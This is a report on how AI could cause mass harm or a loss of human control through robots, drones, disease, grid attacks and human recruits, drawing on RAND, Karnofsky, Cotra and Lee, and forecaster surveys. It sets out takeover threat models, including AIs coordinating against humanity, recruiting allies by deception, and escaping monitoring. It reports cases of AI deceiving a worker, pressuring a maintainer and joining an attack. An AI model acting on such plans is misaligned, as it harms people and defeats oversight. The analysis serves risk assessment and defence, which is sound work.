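The table gives no probabilities or casualty figures. It counts one mass-casualty event as less than catastrophic, although a single event could easily exceed California's threshold of fifty people killed or seriously injured. An individual could therefore cause mass harm in the legal sense without reaching the table's last column.

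The researchers assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. They accept that experts disagree on when it will arrive. They exclude robots that states build and deploy for war, so their paper covers hijacked delivery drones but not military swarms.

Their concern about China depends less on AGI. Many leading makers of humanoids are Chinese, and a manufacturer that controls a robot's updates does not need to hack it. This is true of manufacturers in any country, but a company that sabotaged its own products would probably lose its foreign customers permanently. That risk is a strong deterrent in peacetime but much weaker if the company's government expects a war.

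### What remains if the AI is modest

Some attacks on robots and vehicles are much more plausible without AGI than others. Once an attacker has access to a fleet, stopping it takes almost no intelligence, because most robots and driverless cars already have a stop command. Hundreds of cars standing in the street, as some of Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut, could block ambulances.

Misdirecting a fleet is not much harder, because the vehicles can already drive to an address. In September 2022 hackers sent dozens of taxis to the same place in Moscow by placing false orders with Yandex, a ride-hailing company. The taxis, which had human drivers, caused a traffic jam that lasted about 40 minutes. Driverless cars would have gone there too, with nobody on board able to turn them around.

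The hard part of hijacking a robot or vehicle is usually finding a way in. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers used no AI, but they had years of experience with car software. In September 2025 other researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots that could have let one infected robot infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum. The best AI models are making this kind of expertise less scarce. Once someone has found a flaw, a crude program could exploit it many times, as happened with WannaCry.

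If someone sent all 3,000 of Waymo's cars out of control at once, one death or serious injury for every 60 cars would total about fifty, which is roughly California's threshold. Among two million cars with driver assistance, one for every 40,000 would be enough. Chin defines a catastrophe as the death of several million people, and to reach that, each of the 3,000 driverless cars would have to kill about a thousand. A shared flaw could therefore cause mass harm on the scale of California's threshold, but civilian fleets would have to be vastly larger before it could cause a catastrophe by Chin's definition.

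To cause even fifty casualties with driverless cars, an attacker would have to do more than command them to stop or drive somewhere. The cars have software that tries to avoid collisions, and the attacker would have to defeat it on many cars before the company shut down the fleet. No published case shows anybody doing this.

Getting different kinds of robot to act together against people is much harder still. Berman and colleagues found that a model's success depended as much on the robot's body and controls as on the model. Anyone who hijacked cars, drones and humanoids would need a working controller for each. The robots would also need to cope with locked doors, flat batteries and people who fought back. If a commercial model operated them from the cloud, its provider could cut the connection.

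People could supply some of the planning that a modest AI lacks, for instance by choosing a time for every hijacked vehicle to stop. AI can also help them learn to use the machines. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise programmed a robot dog, and the team with Claude got more done, faster, than the team with only the internet. But people who arranged a few simple actions in advance would be much less dangerous than the intelligent robot insurgency that Vermeer and colleagues describe, because the people's machines could not adapt once defenders responded.

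### Accidents, bad instructions and gaps in the law

Most physical harm from civilian robots will probably be less dramatic. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists causes that range from broken hardware to badly specified goals. In one example, a robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen. A robot trained in simulation may also fail when the real world differs from the simulation. The paper cites several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Part of the increase may come from the pace of work around the robots rather than from collisions.

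Researchers have also got robots that run on language models to accept harmful instructions.

Better refusals would solve only part of this problem. Feng and colleagues point out that a filter for harmful text cannot detect whether a movement is safe. An instruction to put a pan down is harmless in most kitchens but dangerous if a child is standing in the way. Someone could also cause a crash by feeding a vehicle false data about its position, without giving it any instruction. The researchers therefore want robots to check each proposed action against physical limits, and hardware to block unsafe commands whatever their origin.

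Hardware limits are attractive because they work equally well against a fault, a hacker and a bad decision by an AI. The international standard ISO/TS 15066 already limits how hard robots that work beside people may press or strike them. This approach suits a kitchen robot, which can do its job gently, but it helps much less with a car, which has to travel at dangerous speeds to be useful.

The law has not kept up with machines that change after purchase. Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules suit neither highly autonomous robots nor ones that keep learning. If an inspector certifies a robot in January and the maker replaces its AI model in March, the January test is a poor guide to how the robot will now behave. It is also unclear who should pay when such a robot hurts someone, since the fault may lie with its owner, its maker or the company that supplied the model.

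European rules both overlap and leave gaps. Perlo and colleagues describe the combined requirements of the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules as confusing and tangled. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Its new Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from January 2027. To close the gaps, Perlo and colleagues propose mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability, and industry standards that could apply until legislation is ready.

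### What the safeguards would cost

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid. Safe design is at the base, so a robot that breaks down goes somewhere harmless and waits. Security comes next, to stop people from tampering with or hacking a robot. Laws are at the top, from liability and safety standards to outright bans.

Several of their proposals seem to have few drawbacks. A gardening robot can do its job with a low top speed, and few civilian robots need to carry a weapon. The researchers also suggest letting robots install updates only while plugged in at an authorised station. This would delay urgent fixes, but not by much for a robot that must recharge every two hours.

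Other proposals could create new weaknesses. The researchers want robots to obey radio signals to keep away or shut down, and want authorised people to be able to take control remotely. These channels would be useful when a robot malfunctions, but a hacker who learned to imitate the signals could stop every machine that obeys them. The channels would therefore need at least as much protection as the robots' ordinary controls.

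The remedy with the greatest drawbacks is to favour specialised robots over general ones. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid, and they would make manufacturers justify each extra capability. Factories can often arrange their work around specialised machines, but households can't easily do so. Rivière and Denain think many people would pay around $20,000 for a robot that reliably folded laundry and cleaned, but a family is unlikely to buy a separate machine for every chore. People who need help with many small tasks, such as someone with a disability who wants to live at home, would lose the most.

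The researchers accept that most, if not all, comprehensive restrictions would also harm the economy. They would reserve the strictest ones for sensitive places and for robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough computing power to run an AGI. If Isola is right, a cheap robot could get its intelligence from the cloud, so limits on onboard computing power may do little and controlling who can connect to the robot would matter more. If AGI were banned in robot controllers, a manufacturer could always claim that its model fell short, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

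Bans on general designs seem hard to justify for robots with today's abilities, but protected updates and limits on force are already worth having. Vermeer and colleagues argue that regulators should act now, while designs and standards are still fairly easy and cheap to change. Their argument is most convincing for hardware, because a maker can tighten a software limit with an update years later but can't install a weaker motor or a separate emergency stop remotely.

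## Whether an AI would need machines or could rely on people

Robots are still too few and too clumsy for an AI to use them to kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. But an AI might not need robots if it could get people to do the physical work.

Extinction means every human dies. After a lasting loss of control, people might survive but could no longer correct or switch off the AI systems running their economies and armies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people mean different things by "doom" and that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of AI killing off humanity.

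Few people have described in detail how either outcome would happen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the newspaper that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies recruit.

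### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report by three RAND researchers, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's study of robots, explains the reasoning behind it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out. The researchers examined whether an AI could succeed, without considering whether it would try.

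One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, because three people cannot think of everything a more intelligent system might do.

For nuclear war, the researchers imagined an AI launching all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. They concluded that this would be cataclysmic but would probably leave some survivors, who might rebuild. They also thought that strict safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used. The Los Angeles Times reports that this could change if governments bring AI into launch decisions or an AI gains unauthorised access.

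They worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in every 1.6 million. Many communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would also have to find and kill people the disease had not reached. All of this would come after the laboratory work, which most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed to complete.

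RAND could not determine whether the disease scenario was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer's article goes further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, in which someone deliberately heats the planet until people cannot live on it. The report called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis. But it said it was unclear how AI would play a key part, because the main obstacles are running a very large industrial operation and hiding it from international monitors.

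From these scenarios the researchers derived four conditions that an AI would have to meet to cause extinction:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. It can persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection.
4. It can survive and keep working without people to maintain it.

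Vermeer writes that an AI that didn't meet all four conditions would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met them all, perhaps unintentionally. He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people would lose large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, watch for pandemics more closely and invest in AI safety research.

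### Are the four conditions necessary?

RAND counted only the death of every human. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI could take control first and bring about extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Taking control would require far fewer deaths, according to the reply, which cites the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people.

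The comparison makes taking control look too easy. Germany had already invaded and then occupied the country with a large army, and the Dutch government continued the war from London. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. But the occupation also supports the reply, because the Germans ran the Netherlands largely through Dutch officials and police. A fairly small force can control a large population if enough people keep doing their jobs.

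The reply also criticizes RAND for considering only three methods, when a superintelligence might find others. Commenters objected that the reply gave no example of another method. Both objections are fair, because RAND's failure to find more methods is weak evidence that none exist, and nobody can judge the likelihood of a method without a description of it.

A direct attack seems to require an objective of extinction, because otherwise nothing would pursue the survivors in remote places. After a lasting loss of control, an AI that ran the world for some other purpose might still wipe people out, as people have unintentionally wiped out many species, often by taking over their land. RAND's report describes another possibility, in which a collapse leaves the survivors so vulnerable that a later natural disaster kills them. A person could also supply the objective, so we can infer little from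 this condition about how able the AI must be.

Killing or confining people requires some control of the physical world, but an AI need not have that control itself. The RAND report says an AI would need "the assistance of humans or the availability of generally capable robotics", so the reply is not quite fair in criticising it for requiring capable robots when an AI could simply hire people. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* was particularly concerned about AI agents that gain access to financial networks, key infrastructure or physical tools. Access to financial networks matters because an AI could use it to pay people who already have the tools.

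Persuasion and concealment matter most when an AI's preparations take a long time and people would stop them if they knew. They matter less if people have already given the AI authority, for example if a government lets it decide whether to launch missiles. According to RAND's analysis, though, even a nuclear war would not cause human extinction.

Surviving without human maintainers is the hardest condition for an AI to meet. The report argues that if enough people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, leaving nothing to pursue the survivors. A lasting loss of control doesn't require this condition, though, because people could keep running the power stations. An AI that wanted to replace them could wait until it had enough robots. The reply says the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans, but this assumes that it could keep power all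 that time despite revolts, breakdowns and rival AIs.

### People as hands

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, made a well-known case that AIs could rely on people in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. In his view, they could succeed without being superintelligent if each could do whatever a person can do when working remotely and there were enough of them.

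Training an AI takes much more computing power than running a copy of it. Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run even more copies. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

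Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could recruit human allies through promises, threats or deception, and these allies could acquire property and computers in their own names. The authorities might then struggle to recognise the danger. He also expects people to put AI in charge of more of the economy without being recruited, because it is profitable.

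The estimate of several hundred million copies assumes that running a copy takes far less computing power than training the system. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the same computers would run a few million, roughly the number of people in the American armed forces. His argument could survive that change, but it depends more heavily on the assumption that the AIs would coordinate against people. Even in the attack on Hugging Face, a large minority of OpenAI's agents did not join in, although all were part of the same test. Systems from competing companies might be even harder to unite, and some might report the others.

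Recruiting allies also takes persuasion, and AI has become very good at some forms of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A separate group chatted about something unrelated, to show how much ratings changed without persuasion.

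| Human persuaders | How much further AI moved opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

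These results make it plausible that an AI could win political support or raise money, both of which could help it gain power. They are much weaker evidence that it could persuade someone to commit a serious crime, because people already approve of giving to a children's charity, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The AI's advantage also came from supplying a lot of information quickly, which may not help much when the listener's objection is moral.

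Deception could get around that objection, because people often do a task without knowing what it is for. In a safety test described in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card (2023), the model asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. Researchers operated the freelancing website on the model's behalf, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could hire people by itself.

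In a British test in August 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Its approach was more manipulative than GPT-4's, but the maintainer had a reason to be careful.

One person's refusal gives little protection if an agent can approach many people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 would agree to help with something plainly harmful. An agent that asked a million people would recruit a hundred. But if 1% of those it asked told the police, there would be 10,000 reports. An AI that needs accomplices who know the plan therefore has to choose between reaching many people and staying hidden, unless it can identify willing people beforehand. It would have less trouble recruiting people for work that seemed harmless.

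Recruits would also face the same practical obstacles as anyone else. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and persuaded trained scientists to make weapons for mass killing. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than such an attack might have. Willing recruits were not enough for the cult, though a very able AI could perhaps have given it better advice.

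### How long AI will depend on people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for a system that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. It would have to run power stations, mine materials, make chips and build the robots that did this work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate published by *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

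Cotra and Lee disagree partly about whether robots are limited mainly by software or also by hardware. Cotra thinks poor software is the main reason that humanoids are not yet very useful. If so, better AI could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has densely packed touch receptors and fine control, and it heals after a cut. A person can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. A million robots that each broke down once a week would need about 143,000 repairs every day.

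Software can make up for some weaknesses in robots' hands. For example, robots have learned to put a key in a lock without a sense of touch. But better software cannot do much about worn motors or batteries that last two hours.

Cotra argues that if suitable robots existed and production doubled every year, forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels. Between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoids were shipped in 2025. If production doubled annually from there, it would reach a million a year in six or seven years and 100 million a year in about 13 years. Shipments have recently grown faster than that. Lee accepts that manufacturing trends can be predictable once a product works, but doubts that today's humanoids are the start of such a trend. He once expected sidewalk delivery robots to spread quickly because they seemed useful and nearly ready. Six years later, the company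 making them had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere.

Knowledge is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because so much depends on experience with particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since automating chip production is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will also learn faster by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, so this disagreement also depends on whether such robots will work.

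She also thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological ones. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. There is little evidence to settle this part of the dispute.

The number of people AI still needs may matter more than whether it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If the figure is 30 million and the amount of AI stays the same, automating 99% of their work would leave 300,000 people, and automating 99.9% would leave 30,000. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers depends on the cooperation of whole societies. Cotra worries that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, it could manage with a few volunteers or people it had coerced.

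Lee thinks the number of people an AI needs will stay much higher than that for a long time. Robots may do 99% of a job, but somebody still has to be there for the rest. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and someone has to climb the telephone poles. Counting only the total hours of human work would therefore underestimate how many people an AI needs.

Lee accepts that AI could become able to run a society a decade or more before robots can do everything. The AI would make the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions. This would take tens of millions of people, and Lee hopes they would refuse. Any argument that AI's dependence on people keeps them safe is weakest here, because dependence gives people power only if they can refuse together. People who rely on the same AI for their wages, food and information might find that hard.

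### The industrial explosion

AI could also acquire machines without seizing them, if people built them for profit. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that this could happen very fast. AI would first direct human workers, who could produce about ten times as much within a few years. Robots would later replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of these factories could double about once a year even with today's physical technology. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become about 10 million in ten years. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

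The argument relies on a feedback loop that the present economy lacks. Factories today can make more machines but not more workers, so growth slows when labour runs short. If machines could do all the work, including making and repairing each other, a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth.

Critics doubt that the loop would close so easily. Lee's point about the last 1% of a job applies here, since factories that still need people cannot multiply faster than workers can be found. A single scarce part can also limit growth. If each new factory needs a transformer that takes two years to arrive, capacity cannot double every year, however quickly robots do everything else. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can adapt to it, which has usually taken decades.

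In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to very fast economic growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. This seems right for the robot-factory stage. The last stage, with tiny self-copying machines, is far more speculative because nobody has built anything close to them.

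An industrial explosion would make a lasting loss of control easier, since an AI would no longer have to recruit as many people or hide a factory. But people would have to permit, finance and supply much of the early growth and would almost certainly notice it, so they would have chances to require separate controls on the robots before there were millions of them.

### What takes ability and what takes access

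Access can replace intelligence at some steps of these scenarios but not others. For each step, the table compares what an AI would need if it worked alone with what it would need if people helped.

| Step | If the AI must do it alone | If people help |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining control of weapons or infrastructure | Hacking or deception at or beyond the current frontier | Almost no ability, if its owners hand over control |
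| Getting physical work done | Capable robots, which do not yet exist in large numbers | Money and ordinary instructions, for tasks that seem harmless |
| Keeping power and chips available | Automation of mining, manufacturing and repair | Little, as long as people keep working |
| Holding power against resistance | Long-range planning across many fields | Less, if loyal people do the planning |
| Killing isolated survivors | Planning, mobility and survival without human support | Much the same, plus helpers willing to see humanity end |

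A system of modest ability could therefore play a part in one of these scenarios, for example by flying drones for a government that wanted to crush resistance. The government would then have taken control, using the AI as a tool. To take control itself, an AI would have to respond over months or years when people cut its power, stopped its payments or turned against it. Current evidence that AI can carry out long attacks comes from computer networks, where it does not need anyone's loyalty.

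Causing human extinction would require still more of an AI. RAND's researchers expected some people to survive even if an AI had unlimited access to today's weapons. It would then have to kill the survivors without the workers who had kept it running, so it would need to be both highly capable and nearly self-sufficient, or have human allies who could finish the killing without it.

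## The routes compared: ability needed, growth of harm, warning time and safeguards

Very few routes could plausibly lead to human extinction, but several could kill hundreds or thousands of people. An attacker using drones must launch about twice as many to double the harm, whereas infections from a contagious disease can double every few days without any further action by the attacker. Differences like this affect how much warning people get and which safeguards are worth paying for.

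### How harm grows

For armed drones and hijacked robots or vehicles, the arithmetic is simple:

casualties = number of machines × success rate × casualties per successful machine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker launches 1,000 drones, 20% of them reach a target, and each of those kills or injures one person, causing 200 casualties. A better AI pilot could raise the success rate to 100% at most, which would multiply the harm by five. To cause more harm than that, the attacker would need more drones or deadlier ones.

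The success rate can also depend on the number of machines. If a city's defences can stop 500 drones in a night, 100 get through in an attack by 600 and 700 get through in an attack by 1,200. Twice as many drones then do seven times the harm. Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of drones once people have taken shelter, because later drones find fewer targets.

For a disease, the most important number is R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, follows from the *final-size equation*:

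z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

The equation comes from working out how likely a person is to escape infection. Suppose everyone mixes evenly and each infected person exposes R0 others at random. If a share z of the population gets infected, the average person is exposed R0·z times. The number of exposures varies from person to person, and the chance of having none is exp(−R0·z). That chance must equal 1 − z, the share of people who escape infection.

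When R0 is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease. The share is 58% when R0 is 1.5 and 94% when it is 3. The equation does not include the number of people infected at the start, so a thousand first cases lead to almost the same total as ten, only sooner. An attacker using a contagious disease therefore doesn't need to produce much of it, whereas one using drones needs many.

If R0 is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so the outbreak dies out before it reaches any noticeable share of the population. Health authorities can therefore end an outbreak by reducing R, the number of people each case infects, to below one. Each early case then leads to about 1/(1 − R) cases in total, including itself. In an invented city of a million people, a disease with an R0 of 2 that kills 1% of those infected would kill about 8,000 people if left alone. If isolation and vaccination prevent 60% of infections,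 starting at 100 cases, R falls to 0.8, those 100 cases become about 500, and about five people die. Measures that stop little more than half of transmission can thus prevent nearly all the deaths if they start early and continue until the last case.

Real epidemics usually infect a smaller share of the population than the equation predicts, because people become more careful and don't mix evenly. The equation also assumes that immunity lasts.

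A self-spreading computer program multiplies too, but it can infect only machines with a flaw it can exploit. If it starts on one machine and doubles every hour, it reaches 100,000 machines in about 17 hours. If only 100,000 have the flaw, it stops there. A software company can fix the flaw for millions of customers in a day, much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population. Unlike WannaCry, an AI agent that found new flaws as owners fixed the old ones could increase the number of machines it can infect.

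Harm per machine varies enormously. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers with no confirmed deaths, while a flaw in the much smaller 737 MAX fleet contributed to 346 deaths.

For an outage, deaths depend on how many people lose the service and for how long:

deaths = people affected × days × added deaths per person per day

Puerto Rico had roughly 900 deaths per million people over an average of 84 days without electricity, or about 11 per million per day, which is close to New York's rate in 2003. The match is partly luck, because the hurricane also killed people in other ways. But if ten per million per day is roughly right for places that receive outside help, an outage that affected 10 million people for 30 days would kill about 3,000. Repairing the damage in half the time would halve the deaths. A failure can spread within minutes, but only across the connected grid.

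The harm from a contagious disease is limited only by the world's population, so it is much easier to imagine a disease killing millions than drones or a blackout doing so.

### The routes side by side

In the table, warning time is the time between the first sign of trouble and when most of the harm has occurred. Reversibility refers to stopping the process and repairing the damage, since deaths cannot be reversed. None of the precedents required modern AI.

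| | Disease | Attack on ordinary computers | Attack on power, water or plants | Faulty automatic control | Armed drones | Hijacked robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability floor | High with novices, lower with trained users | Low for crude attacks, near the frontier for defended networks | Low for a short stoppage, high for a long outage | Almost none | Low, if the owner does not care whom they kill | Low once inside, higher to get in |
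| Access needed | Materials and a laboratory | A network connection | The controls and knowledge of the site | The system already has it | Thousands of drones and launch sites | A fleet's controls or updates |
| Main bottleneck | Laboratory work | Turning a break-in into injuries | Safety devices and staff | Backups and alert staff | Supply, launch and defences | Getting in and causing crashes |
| Largest precedent | 1977 pandemic, possibly an accident: about 700,000 deaths | NotPetya: about $10 billion | Ukraine, 2015: 225,000 customers lost power | 2003 blackout: 50 million people lost power | Homs, 2023: 89 deaths | Moscow, 2022: a 40-minute traffic jam |
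| Warning time | Days to weeks | Minutes to months | Minutes to months | Seconds to months | Minutes to hours | Probably minutes |
| Ease of attribution | Hard | Hard | Hard | Fairly easy | Mixed | Mixed |
| Reversibility | Low once widespread | High with good backups | High unless equipment breaks | High for outages, none for crashes | Ends when the drones run out | Ends when the operator stops the fleet |
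| Best defence | Screening orders and early detection | Fast fixes and backups | Isolated controls and manual operation | Staged updates and varied backups | Monitoring supply, and interceptors | Protected updates and limits on force |

The minimum AI ability needed for the disease route is the most debatable entry, because it depends on whom the AI advises. A novice needs a model that can diagnose mistakes, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one unfamiliar step, which a much weaker model could provide. However, the weaker model's help would also add less to what the biologist could already do.

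The precedent for disease is also uncertain. Many researchers suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial caused the 1977 flu pandemic, and its death toll is a rough estimate. Japan deliberately spread disease in China during the Second World War, but historians disagree widely about how many people died. Natural pandemics have killed far more, so past attacks are a poor guide to how bad a deliberate outbreak could be.

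Warning times are changing fastest for attacks on industrial equipment. Human hackers have spent more than a year inside a grid before striking, whereas a model in Booz Allen's laboratory reached the control zone in minutes. Warning times for failures of automatic control vary widely, because the final stage may last seconds while the fault behind it can stay in service for years. Boeing and its regulators had months to act between the two 737 MAX crashes.

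Attribution matters because governments and criminals are more cautious if they expect investigators to identify them. Investigators can learn from wreckage who made a drone, but not always who launched it, and nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack on Homs. A technical fault is easier to trace because the machine's owner usually wants to find it, although companies may dispute who should pay. AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute if many attackers get similar code from the same few models.

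Screening DNA orders can prevent a biological attack, while early detection can only limit one. Harvard's Belfer Center has published proposals for both, including a central system that could detect a suspicious order even if the customer had split it up, and monitoring of wastewater and air for signs of disease. It also proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. Detection seems more robust than screening because it doesn't depend on guessing the source of an outbreak, but there is a strong case for paying for both.

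### Routes that combine

A cyberattack can give a group access to physical machines that it would struggle to acquire itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has one chance in 10,000 of assembling several thousand driverless cars. If it has one chance in 50 of hacking an existing fleet and one in ten of then making the cars crash, its overall chance is one in 500, which is 20 times its chance of assembling its own fleet. This gain requires no improvement in the AI's driving, because it comes from not having to buy the cars.

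OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous capabilities, counts catastrophes caused by hacking military or industrial systems as a cybersecurity risk. It warns that a model at the Critical cyber level could enable one. It also notes that a model able to escape OpenAI's monitoring would weaken the company's control over every other risk. A single cyber level therefore covers several routes to harm, although an attacker still has to overcome the separate obstacles on each.

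Biology could combine with robotics in a similar way. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model that, when connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. Such a model would remove the need for manual skill, the main bottleneck on the biological route. General-purpose robots are still too clumsy for most of this work, but purpose-built laboratory machines can already do parts of it, so automating it might not require dexterous robots.

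A digital attack that injures nobody directly could also make another disaster much worse, even if the attacker didn't plan it. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems during the Covid-19 pandemic. If testing and isolation were holding R at 0.9 in some later outbreak, each early case would lead to about ten in total. If the loss of hospital computers then raised R to 1.1 and nobody brought it down again, the final-size equation implies that about 18% of the population would become infected.

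Combining routes, however, adds steps, and each one is another chance to fail or get caught. An attacker who wants two disasters at once also needs both to work. The most worrying combinations are probably those in which one route removes a bottleneck from another, as in the example of the cars, rather than elaborate plans that use every route together.

### What forecasters expect

Several surveys have estimated these risks, but each defines the event differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks. The research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the survey in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points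 among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) on AI disasters of any kind. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports an earlier survey of 46 specialists and 22 leading forecasters on human-caused epidemics.

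| Survey | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Late 2025 to 2030 | 21%, or 12% with practical mitigations |
| Forecasting Research Institute, all AI disasters | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
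| Forecasting Research Institute, all AI disasters | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 | Experts 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemics | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | In 2028 | Experts 0.3%, or 1.5% with certain AI abilities |

The 21% figure cannot show which route is most dangerous, because the category covers malicious software, autonomous weapons, powerful explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One expert might have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a cyberattack when they gave the same number. The category also overlaps with a separate one, "dangerous capabilities", which received 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two figures would also be wrong.

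The 21% figure includes events that cause $100 billion in losses, so it is not the chance of a million deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gives the full definition, but its opening sentence describes harm that "could kill millions". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites the 12% figure in an article about AI leaders' fear of a killer pathogen, although that figure also covers cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

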